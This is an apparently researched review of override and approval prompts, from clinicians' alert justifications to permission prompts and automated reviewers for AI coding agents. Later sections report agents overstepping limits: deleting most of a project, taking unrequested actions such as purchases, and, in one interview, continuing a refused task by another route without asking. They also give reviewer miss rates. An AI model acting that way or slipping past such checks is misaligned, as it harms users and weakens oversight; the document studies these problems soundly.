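Most hospitals let the prescriber override an alert once she has given a reason. In principle this makes her think while leaving the decision to her. But the menus of reasons are often poor. Wright and colleagues counted 177 different override reasons for drug-interaction alerts at ten American sites. One site offered 3 and another 100, and many sites included reasons unrelated to drug interactions.

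Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals between 2015 and 2017. Prescribers had to choose a reason from a menu and could then add an explanation.

| Entry | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| "Physician approved override" | 43.3% |
| "No overridden reason selected" | 37.7% |
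| "Physician reviewed drug interaction" | 7.8% |
| "Physician clinical judgement" | 5.5% |
| Free text | 0.3% |
| All other menu items | 5.4% |

The most common reason given for an override only restated that a physician had overridden the alert, and the second most common was that there was no reason. Together they accounted for 81% of the overrides. Of the 13,461 free-text explanations, 68% were meaningless characters such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

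Most of these physicians' overrides were sound, even though the reasons they entered were nearly worthless as records. The poor reasons are therefore not good evidence that the physicians had stopped thinking. Two pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides and judged 79.5% of them appropriate. The sample had roughly equal numbers of each common alert type, while nearly 80% of the hospitals' alerts warned of duplicate drugs. Weighting each type by how often physicians overrode it raises the figure to about 87%.

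Prescribers can also choose plausible reasons from a menu that turn out to be untrue. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, checked 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts against patients' charts at primary care practices in Boston. They chose the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the results do not describe a typical prescriber. Prescribers selected "Will monitor as recommended", the first reason on the menu, in 43.9% of cases. The reviewers considered 121 of these overrides appropriate, but prescribers ordered the test in time after only 43 of them (35.5%), although the software offered to order follow-up tests during the override.

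Prescribers who promised to adjust the dose followed through more often, in 21 of 35 cases. In 78 overrides, the prescriber stated that the patient had already tolerated the combination, and the chart was consistent with this in 63. The abstract suggests there was no evidence for any of these claims, but the detailed results contradict that. In another 80 overrides, the prescriber chose "Other" and left the explanation blank, even though the form asked for one. In 70 of these, the reviewers found a possible reason elsewhere in the notes.

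Staff physicians gave less reliable answers than other prescribers. Based on the counts that Slight and colleagues report, they carried out the stated action in about 47% of cases, compared with about 75% for all other prescribers. This may mean that people learn with experience which answers they can give without following through, but senior physicians may also have had different patients or less time.

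People may often choose the first menu item because it is a common reason, not because it is first. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that the same three reasons were the most common at another hospital, with monitoring (33.0%) followed by dose adjustment (27.1%) and earlier tolerance (25.7%). Shuffling the menu would show how much its order matters. A broken promise to monitor is also ambiguous, because the prescriber may have meant it and forgotten, or the patient may never have gone for the test.

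Required entries can be accurate. *Impact of mandatory indications for outpatient antibiotic orders on accurate tracking* reports that the reason clinicians gave for an antibiotic matched the diagnosis in the chart 95.2% of the time. Clinicians ordering an antibiotic already have a diagnosis in mind, so a true answer takes about as little effort as a false one. The match shows that they were consistent, but their diagnoses could still have been wrong.

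### A justification that colleagues can read

In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tested requiring clinicians to give a reason that others could see when prescribing antibiotics. The 18-month randomized trial involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The researchers counted antibiotic prescriptions for colds, acute bronchitis and flu, for which guidelines advise against antibiotics.

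In the part of the trial called accountable justification, a clinician who ordered an antibiotic for one of these conditions got a prompt to explain why in her own words. According to the trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the prompt offered no ready-made reasons. Her answer went into the patient's record, where colleagues could see it. If she wrote nothing, the record showed that she had given no reason. She didn't have to explain if she cancelled the order.

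The other two measures were emails comparing each clinician's prescribing with that of "top performers" and a screen suggesting other treatments. A practice could have any combination of the three measures or none. The effects below are adjusted for this overlap and for earlier trends.

| Measure | Prescribing rate at the start | At month 18 | Effect relative to control, in percentage points (95% interval) |
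|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 (−9.1 to −2.9) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 (−6.9 to −1.6) |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 (−7.8 to 0.1) |

All the clinicians had training in the guidelines, and prescribing fell by 11 points even in the control group, which had none of the three measures. It fell by 18 points in the group with the justification prompt, so the prompt accounts for about 7 of those points. That effect is substantial, and the gap between the two groups was still wide at month 18.

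The clinicians did not see the prompt often, however. The trial counted 16,959 visits over 18 months, or about 68 per clinician, and the prompt appeared only when a clinician ordered an antibiotic. Even a clinician who kept prescribing at the initial rate of 23% would have seen it about 16 times in these visits. The hospital clinician with 40 prompts a day would see that many in less than half a day. The trial shows that a forcing step can work for a year and a half, but it provides little evidence about steps that people see hundreds of times.

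A smaller pilot trial, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found no significant effect of the justification prompt on these diagnoses. Prescribing for them fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across all groups in the pilot, which left little room for a difference between groups.

### After the prompt was gone

Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, followed the practices for a year after the measures ended. Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) reports that prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification group and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control group. The gap shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6, partly because the control group kept improving, and was no longer significant.

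The peer-comparison group's rate rose only from 4.8% to 6.3% and stayed below the control group's. Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) reports the researchers' suggestion that these clinicians had made careful prescribing part of their "professional self-image", while the others had depended on the prompt. This is plausible but untested. The effect of feedback also partly fades. In *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses*, a separate study of 29 practices, training and peer comparison lowered prescribing from 35.2% to 23.0%, but it rose to 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback stopped.

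Losing an effect after a prompt is removed is different from losing it through repetition. Linder and colleagues' result suggests that the prompt had not taught a lasting habit of thinking, so a hospital that wants the effect has to keep the prompt. Keeping it means more repetitions, which leaves open how long the prompt would work if it appeared more often.

### Changing the diagnosis instead

A clinician could have avoided the prompt by recording a cold as sinusitis, which sometimes needs antibiotics. The trial's main result cannot rule this out, because it covers only visits recorded with one of the three diagnoses. If clinicians had relabelled many colds, the measured prescribing rate would have fallen without patients getting fewer antibiotics.

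The available totals are weak evidence against large-scale relabelling. Relabelling should have reduced visits with the three diagnoses, but they rose by 15%, from 14,753 in the 18 months before the trial to 16,959 during it. However, this total covers all groups, and a bad winter could have hidden some relabelling in the justification group. In the pilot, prescribing also fell for all respiratory diagnoses combined, from 38.7% to 24.2%. Relabelling could not have caused that fall, but the figure also includes clinicians who never saw the prompt. These totals therefore can't rule out that the prompt caused some relabelling.

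In *Mixed-method evaluation of interactive provider dashboards for comparison of outpatient antibiotic prescribing* (2026), a physician assistant at a walk-in clinic admitted to gaming the feedback on his or her prescribing: "I’ve only changed how I play the computer game." *Implementing with intention* (2025) describes a similar bias, in which physicians who prescribe many antibiotics more often diagnose conditions that can justify one. Both papers concern performance measures rather than prompts, but the incentive is the same. The wording of a menu may also affect which answer clinicians choose. In the study of mandatory indications, the bronchitis option had a note saying that antibiotics are typically not indicated, and the entries for bronchitis matched the charts less well than before, perhaps because clinicians avoided that option.

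Counting antibiotic prescriptions across all respiratory visits, whatever the diagnosis, prevents relabelled diagnoses from distorting the result. It also removes clinicians' incentive to relabel.

### Surgical checklists

Surgical teams use a checklist with three parts: Sign In before anaesthesia, Time Out before the first cut, and Sign Out before the patient leaves the room. Like a required reason, the checklist is meant to make people stop and think, but people can complete either one without doing so.

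*Compliance of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist at a Pediatric Surgical Unit* summarises an observational study by Vogts and colleagues in which teams carried out Sign In for 99% of operations but completed an average of only 56% of its items. They carried out Time Out for 94% of operations and completed an average of 69% of its items. A hospital that recorded only whether Sign In had happened would have counted almost perfect compliance, even though teams skipped nearly half the items.

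Teams confirmed the patient's identity and the procedure every time they did Sign In, so the omissions were not random. They may have kept the checks they considered valuable and dropped the rest. Official accounts also leave out such gaps. Hospitals in Colorado described checklists as standard practice, but a statewide survey found that their use was inconsistent. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) therefore sent observers to 854 operations for *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*.

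### When gaming pays

The clinicians who typed "CCCC" made a choice, and a simple calculation shows when that choice is attractive. Let s be the time saved by entering the cheapest acceptable answer instead of thinking. Let v be the value to the clinician of thinking, mostly from errors she would avoid. If q is the chance that somebody reads the answer and d is what an empty one would then cost her, gaming pays when

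s > v + q·d

Suppose a clinician takes 20 seconds to enter an honest reason and one second to type a stray letter. With 40 prompts a day, typing stray letters saves her almost 13 minutes. If nobody reads the answers, she benefits from doing this whenever she thinks considering the prompt honestly is worth less than 19 seconds of her time. Now suppose a colleague reads one answer in 20, and she would give up five minutes to avoid the awkward conversation that follows a meaningless answer. The risk of being caught then offsets 15 of the 19 seconds she saves, so she benefits from typing a stray letter only if she thinks honest consideration is worth less than four seconds.

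The value of thinking depends heavily on how often it prevents an error. If one suggestion in 10 is wrong and careful thought catches half of these, thinking prevents one error in every 20 prompts. Gaming the prompts would then be worthwhile only if a clinician valued preventing an error at less than six and a half minutes of her time, and hardly any clinician would. If she believes that only one suggestion in 1,000 is wrong, she would expect to spend more than ten hours preventing a single error. Gaming is then tempting even for a conscientious person, often because of learned distrust.

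Repetition matters because she learns these values from it. On the first day, she doesn't know whether the software will accept a single letter or who might read it. After a few hundred prompts with no comment from anyone, she knows that q is close to zero. The step then loses its effect, although she still notices it.

The justification trial fits this account. Its prompt also accepted an empty answer, but the missing reason was visible in the patient's record, which raised q·d. The effect was gone a year after the prompt ended, as one would expect if it came from a burden that the prompt imposed. Peer comparison worked almost as well without requiring a written reason, so being seen may have mattered more than composing one. The dialogs whose answers went to an auditor were based on the same idea.

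But the trial had no group whose justifications stayed private, so it can't separate the effect of having an audience from the effects of writing a justification or being reminded. It also differed from the Saudi hospitals in the number of alerts. Inpatient prescribers in those hospitals got 323 alerts per 100 drugs ordered, and answering honestly at that rate would have taken much of their day. A proper test of the audience's effect would give two groups the same prompt equally often and tell only one of them that colleagues will see the answers.

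Having someone read the reasons for overrides may not be enough if the reader can't act on them. Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015) note that pharmacists who review orders often find these reasons ambiguous. If no one asks about a vague reason, the prescriber faces no consequence for giving it, even if a pharmacist has read it.

The calculation omits another option, dropping the action that triggered the prompt. In the antibiotic trial, cancelling the order took as little effort as entering a stray letter, and it was usually the right decision. In the warfarin trial, giving up the drug was also easy, but it was the wrong decision for four patients. Reviewing an AI's treatment suggestions is closer to the warfarin case, because neither accepting nor rejecting a suggestion is safe by default.

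### Reasonable workarounds

Calling all of this gaming may be unfair to the clinicians. Alsaidan and colleagues give the example of a physician who needs to order nine milligrams of warfarin and has to combine tablets of different strengths. Each added tablet can set off an alert about duplicate drugs. The combination is intentional, so the alert is wrong and a detailed explanation from her wouldn't help anyone. The prescribers in Boston who chose "Other" without explaining had mostly documented a possible reason in the notes already, so they would have had to enter the same information twice.

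Workarounds can also protect patients. All four patients who missed treatment in the warfarin trial needed somebody to get past the alert or follow it up, and a little more persistence might have prevented some of the delays. Prescribers used the exemption for Pneumocystis pneumonia just seven times, even though it was easier than making a phone call. Either few of them knew about it or they were unwilling to claim it falsely.

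This defence holds for badly aimed alerts, but physicians can use the same shortcut to dismiss good ones. The pharmacists in the Saudi study judged 86.5% of the sampled overrides of duplicate-drug alerts appropriate, compared with 62% for drug-allergy alerts and 43% for alerts about newly recorded allergies. In the Boston hospitals, which had already removed many false alarms, reviewers still judged 32% of the sampled overrides inappropriate. Physicians can enter "Physician approved override" for either a harmless duplicate or a dangerous allergy, and one who has entered it a hundred times for duplicates may enter it for the allergy out of habit.

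Requiring longer or more detailed reasons would therefore be a mistake for most alerts, because it adds more work for prescribers who answer honestly than for those who paste in a false reason. The first step is to remove the pointless alerts. For those that remain, the software can link the answer to the action, so that choosing "Will monitor as recommended" orders the test unless the prescriber cancels it. Ordering the test then takes less work than skipping it.

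No such action exists when the answer is only "I have checked this suggestion". The hospital can instead have a colleague review a few of those cases each week and talk to the clinician about the decisions, including those where her written reason looked good.

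## Approval prompts in AI coding agents

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software and run commands on the user's computer. Before an action that could do damage, it can show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse it. The user is in much the same position as the clinician with her confirmation box, because the AI's request is usually fine and checking it takes time. Unlike the clinician, the user can usually turn the prompts off.

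Most prompts show the command that the agent will run if approved, but the user may not be able to tell what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file, the prompt showed a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched the file for both the old word and the new one. The user could also tell Codex not to ask about that type of edit again. Only someone who could read the script would know that it changed a single word. Short commands can be just as hard to judge, since one like "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the file contains.

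The number of prompts depends on the product and its settings. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, asked by default before it ran commands or modified files, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Codex and another agent, Cursor, edit files inside the user's project without asking. A programmer using Claude Code can face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. At 200 a day, the programmer would answer as many in four days as the clinician does in a month.

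### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people check these prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the prompt appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

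Anthropic also gave the 1,053 commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model, instead of the user, reviews the agent's actions. The published counts imply the following split.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The reviewer blocked 89% of the commands. Requiring a tester's approval as well would have stopped only six more.

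Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, since the post announces that auto mode is becoming the default. The post does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which matters because a person who refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constantly asking people to confirm commands does not make them safe, but points out that the reviewer still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

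The testers also had little reason to be careful, because they had no project of their own to lose. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 82% of the software practitioners surveyed said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Similarly, browser research found that laboratory participants ignored security warnings more often than people did in everyday use. The 13.6% may therefore be too low for programmers working on their own machines. But real dangerous commands are probably rarer and less obvious than the ones in the test, which would make them easier to miss.

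### How much of the failure came from repetition

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop in the refusal rate from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the command's position. Even if it did, a time limit on sessions could bias the comparison, because testers who read carefully would get through fewer prompts and rarely reach the fiftieth. For example, if careful testers refused half of all dangerous commands and hasty ones refused none, the rate would fall from 17% to 5% if 34% of the people tested early were careful but only 10% of those tested late were, even if no one became less attentive.

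The late figure is also based on few refusals. If testers refused most often early on, at most about 28% of them can have been in the late group, because a larger share would bring the overall rate below 13.6%. That is at most about 300 people and 15 refusals.

If the drop is real, it is about as fast per prompt as the decline in the app store experiment. The odds of refusal fell by a factor of almost four. If that fall was spread over 50 prompts, the odds halved about every 25 prompts, compared with every 26 static warnings for the students. The match may be a coincidence, since some testers had seen many more than 50 prompts and the students had nights and weekends to recover.

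However, repetition within the session can explain only a small part of the failure. If all the testers had refused at the early rate of 17%, there would have been about 179 refusals instead of 143, so the later decline accounts for about 36 of the 910 approvals. The other testers might have approved because they had little at stake, did not recognise the danger or had learned to click through similar prompts before the study. The study has no baseline data on how people respond to the first few prompts they ever see.

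The cause of the drop is also unclear. Habituation, learned click-through and fatigue could each explain it. So could learned distrust, since the earlier prompts had given the testers no reason to expect danger. Anthropic reports no test that would separate these causes, such as bringing testers back the next morning or changing the key that approves a command.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The interviews suggest several reasons. One person "stopped caring" after noticing that the agent kept asking for similar permissions, which fits either habituation or learned distrust. Another found careful reading exhausting, but had also become more cautious after reading "horror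 stories" about agents. A third person often approved requests in a rush to finish something.

In the survey of volunteers, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. The survey does not contradict the 13.6% refusal rate, because the testers had different work and different stakes, but it is a reason to doubt that asking people how carefully they read is enough.

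### Approved commands and rejected plans

In ordinary use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before starting. Anthropic interprets the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex, and the difference between prompts and plans as a sign that people scrutinise plans more.

Neither figure shows this by itself. Even a user who read every prompt perfectly would approve most commands if few were dangerous, and high override rates for medical alerts are ambiguous for the same reason. Users may also reject most of the 3% for reasons other than danger. For example, they might refuse a harmless command because it is a clumsy way to do the job.

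The same applies to plans. A programmer may reject one because she prefers another library or has thought of a better idea. To show that people take more care over plans, researchers would need to know which plans were flawed and whether people rejected those more often than sound ones. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, even extra questions about a plan did not clearly reduce overreliance. Still, plans have advantages over commands because they appear less often, are written in ordinary language and involve choices the user probably has an opinion about.

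Users approved 93% of prompts in Anthropic's earlier post, so the share they reject seems to have fallen from 7% to 3%. People may be paying less attention, or better models may be making fewer objectionable requests. The mix of users and prompts may also have changed, because many people have set the agent to stop asking.

### Standing permissions

A standing permission lets the agent take a given kind of action without asking again. It differs from habituation, in which the user still sees the prompt but responds to it less.

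By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. If these are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one with hardly any limits. Separately, 62% of users had at some point turned off all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

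These users are avoiding friction, but they aren't necessarily careless. One may run the agent on a machine that holds nothing valuable, and another may have answered the same question about a harmless test command 50 times. But a rule written for one situation also applies in others. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

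Zhong and colleagues analysed that case and 289 other public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. User review was a factor in 105 of the 290. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt had not given enough information for a sensible decision (some reports involved both). The reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong. People who approve everything may also run their agents for longer and so have more accidents, even if each action is no riskier.

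Experienced users let coding agents run without manual approval more often than new users do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an early-2026 Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users check each step in advance, while experienced ones let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong.

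This is plausible, but the extra interruptions may not replace the lost checks. A user who no longer sees prompts can object only by interrupting, so some interruptions may be refusals she would have given at a prompt. Interruptions may also come too late, since stopping an agent does not restore a file it has already deleted. People who disliked Claude Code's independence may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would make the experienced group more trusting even if no individual changed.

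Salerno and colleagues argue that software should not treat repeated approval as a preference, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline. An agent that stopped prompting users after they had clicked "allow" many times would have the same flaw as a medical filter that hides the alerts a doctor has stopped reading.

### Rules that users write in advance

People might do better if they set permissions before work begins, when no task is waiting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

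One group approved or refused every action. A second group reviewed only ten actions, because a model had already allowed eight necessary ones. A third group set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| Design | Prompts per person | Share of unrequested actions refused at a prompt | Share stopped in total |
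|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% | 60% |
| Automated review first | 10.0 | 54% | 54% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 33% | 40% |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, the share of unrequested actions stopped was 20 percentage points lower with rules than with individual approval of every action (95% interval 8 to 32). Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had personally approved 133.

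It is unclear why this group approved so much, but perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already taken precautions. Comparing refusals at a prompt is slightly unfair, since people who had chosen "never" for a category no longer saw prompts about it. But the totals include the actions that "never" blocked, so this cannot explain the weaker protection overall.

Many of the approvals were harmless. In the group that approved every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, even though the task did not require it. Others contradicted the participants' earlier answers. Before the simulated day began, participants with rules had said the assistant should never take certain actions. They later saw prompts for 56 of these actions and approved 24.

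The experiment is also a small test of better-aimed prompts. Unrequested actions made up 39% of the prompts for people who saw everything and 70% for those who saw only what the model passed on. The second group did not refuse unrequested actions more often. Ten prompts in an 11-minute study may be too few for people to notice that they are worth reading.

### Replacing prompts with automated review

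Anthropic has responded by leaving most approvals to a second model. In Claude Code, this reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower check then examines the actions flagged by the first. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions manually.

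This removes most of the repetition. In the study with paid testers, the reviewer's block rate did not change with session length. It also causes few interruptions, because the two checks together blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

The evidence is weaker for the cases that matter most, those in which Claude goes further than the user wanted. In the earlier post, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions of this kind. With so few cases, the 95% interval is about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it could treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history. Some of the 52 actions were collected because an employee had refused them, so attentive people do catch mistakes of this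 kind. Anthropic says that the reviewer is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions came from real use, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on more sensitive systems. Auto mode's rate of harm would also look lower if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in that mode. A model graded the sessions in both groups.

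Despite these weaknesses, the case for automated review is strong for someone who approves every prompt without reading it, but much less clear for someone who reads them. The study does not identify which participants read the prompts. A fairer comparison would let programmers work on their own projects and measure how often each method stops harmless actions as well as dangerous ones. Anthropic has not reported whether users pay more attention to the few prompts that remain, although habituation theory predicts they should.

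A hospital would find this solution harder to copy. Claude Code's reviewer can often judge an action by comparing it with what the user asked for. A wrong treatment suggestion may still match what the clinician asked for, so recognising the error requires knowing what is wrong with the patient. A second AI with the same gaps in medical knowledge would approve many of the first AI's mistakes.

### Fewer and more informative requests

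The alternative is to ask people less often, and about something they can judge. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) support this in the Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They consider it impossible for people to approve every step of a long task. They recommend deciding when to involve a person based on how risky and reversible an action is, and relaxing the requirements as an agent proves reliable. Researchers have also begun to model how often an agent should ask.

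Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that removes much of the need to ask the user for approval in advance. It keeps the agent's changes separate from the user's real files until she accepts them. The agent can inspect the effects of each command and undo its own mistakes. When it finishes, the user sees a list of the files it added, changed, renamed or deleted. While the agent is working, YoloFS prompts her only about sensitive access, such as reading a private key, because reading a secret can't be undone. The prompt shows the file's name and whether the agent is trying to read or change it, so she doesn't have to interpret a script.

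In tests on 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as they did without it (99%) and needed less input from users. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent treated the harmful changes as part of the task, so only the user's final review could catch them. The errors left for that review will therefore tend to be the hardest to see.

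Salerno and colleagues suggest that a prompt should say whether the user can reverse the action and how. They also want users to be able to reject an approach as well as a single command, because an agent may respond to a refusal by trying another way to do the same thing. One interviewee refused several requests, then saw the agent continue with a different approach without asking, and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusal. If refusing seems to achieve nothing, users have less reason to read the next prompt.

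Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Safety then depends less on the user's attention and the reviewer's accuracy, but an agent often needs access to the things it could damage.

More informative requests will help only if people act on the information. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions that included the amount of money, the recipient or the data involved, and they still approved between 40% and 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. A final review could also lose its effect, because a programmer who reviews one list of changes per session will have seen 750 lists by her 750th session, and nearly all will have been fine. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 74% of respondents said they manually reviewed an agent's changes, but 42% sometimes shortened or skipped reading its reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much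 information.

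## AI advice used over several sessions

Cognitive forcing was meant to improve people's decisions about whether an AI's advice is right, which differ from a coding agent user's decisions about whether an action may go ahead. Hardly anyone has tested what happens to a forcing step on AI advice after the first session. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that researchers have evaluated such designs mainly within single sessions. Trials that repeat a forcing step over days or weeks and compare it with the same advice given without the step are hard to find. The closest is a study of programming hints in which each student encountered the step about four times.

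Other studies have followed people's reliance on AI over many tasks or several days without testing a forcing step. They show how overreliance changes without one, which is the baseline needed to test whether the step's effect fades. Suppose clinicians with a forcing step accept 30% of wrong suggestions in week one and 40% in week ten, while clinicians without it go from 45% to 55%. Both groups have become less careful, but the step still lowers acceptance of wrong suggestions by 15 percentage points, as it did in week one.

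### Fifty tasks in one session or in ten

Experiments on AI advice often give people 20 to 50 similar tasks in a row. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) suspected that this makes participants complacent and so causes some of the overreliance the experiments report. They asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from a list of five. A simple statistical model's prediction appeared above each biography from the start, so the study had no forcing step. One prediction in each block of five was wrong.

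Some participants did all 50 tasks in one session. Others did ten sessions of five tasks, at least an hour apart, through links sent to their phones. In both groups, some people also saw coloured highlights explaining the prediction. The figures below come from the paper's regression models.

| Group | Overreliance, first block | Overreliance, last block | Seconds on first task | Seconds on last task |
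|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session, no explanations | 47% | 60% | 24 | 10 |
| One session, explanations | 47% | 60% | 26 | 13 |
| Ten sessions, no explanations | 56% | 51% | 51 | 26 |
| Ten sessions, explanations | 58% | 71% | 53 | 28 |

In the model, overreliance rose by the same amount, 13 percentage points, in three of the four groups. People also agreed with the predictions more often overall, so they accepted more of the correct ones too.

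If fatigue had caused the rise in overreliance, breaks of an hour or more should have removed most of it. They did not for people who saw explanations, but overreliance fell slightly among those who had breaks and no explanations. That exception is hard to interpret because each group had about 12 people, so one person could move a block's figure by eight points, and because Zhang and colleagues added the term for the exception after seeing a hint of it in the data. The apparent harm from splitting the work into ten sessions is also doubtful. It is highly significant in the regression, which treats repeated answers from the same person as independent, but not in a test on each participant's overall score (p = .21).

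The general upward trend is better supported (p = .001), but its cause is unclear. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may come to trust an AI over time, whether or not the tasks tire them. They also report that participants found the ten sessions annoying, so the short sessions may not have been very restful. They call for a larger study.

Their block-by-block measure of overreliance would be useful in tests of forcing, because an average over 26 questions, like the one Buçinca and colleagues report, can't show whether forcing helped as much on the last question as on the first.

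### Returning to the same AI on different days

In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) ran three sessions, two days apart. In each session, participants did two searches on a housing website, where only one of 12 houses met all the requirements. They could go through the listings themselves or click for a suggestion from an "intelligent system", which they could submit at once or check against the requirements first. The suggestions within a session were either all correct or all incorrect, and the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the eight possible sequences across the three sessions. Of the 255 people who started, the analysis covers 201 who completed all three sessions.

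When the system was always right, the share of people who submitted its suggestion after looking at it rose from 35% in the first search to 89% in the sixth.

Getting right suggestions at first also made people more likely to accept wrong ones later, at least for a while. The published percentages imply that people who got right suggestions in the first session and wrong ones in the second submitted the wrong house in about 27% of the second session's searches, compared with about 4% for people who got wrong suggestions in both sessions. People who got right suggestions in the first two sessions and wrong ones in the third submitted the wrong ones in only about 8% of the third session's searches, but just 25 people had that sequence. Practice may also have helped, since participants overall found the right house in 78% of searches in the first session and 92% in the third.

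Overreliance therefore did not grow steadily with exposure in this study. But checking a house, which took one click and a comparison with a short list of requirements, is much easier than checking a treatment.

In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), Kahr and colleagues had people estimate the jail terms in 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI, a task where the right answer is harder to verify. People's willingness to follow the advice did not decline over the 20 cases, and the trust they reported rose when the AI was accurate. In a second study of this task, *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), participants made their own estimate before they saw the AI's. A third, *The Trust Recovery Journey* (2024), examined whether the timing of the AI's errors matters.

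Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), combines this work with a delivery-planning experiment that ran for four sessions over two weeks. It concludes that early experiences can anchor people's behaviour, leading them to rely on the AI too much or too little for a time. With familiarity, participants also became more tolerant of the AI's errors, which the thesis says may not always be appropriate.

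The field study *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) covers the longest period of use, based on interviews with logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years. They had come to trust the system even though they could clearly point out its flaws. Inconsistencies and frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted that trust because they made the system harder to understand and control. The experts also overrode some correct decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being, which would look like mistakes in a log of overrides. Interviews can't show how often the experts accepted a bad plan, and people who never came to trust the system may have left the job.

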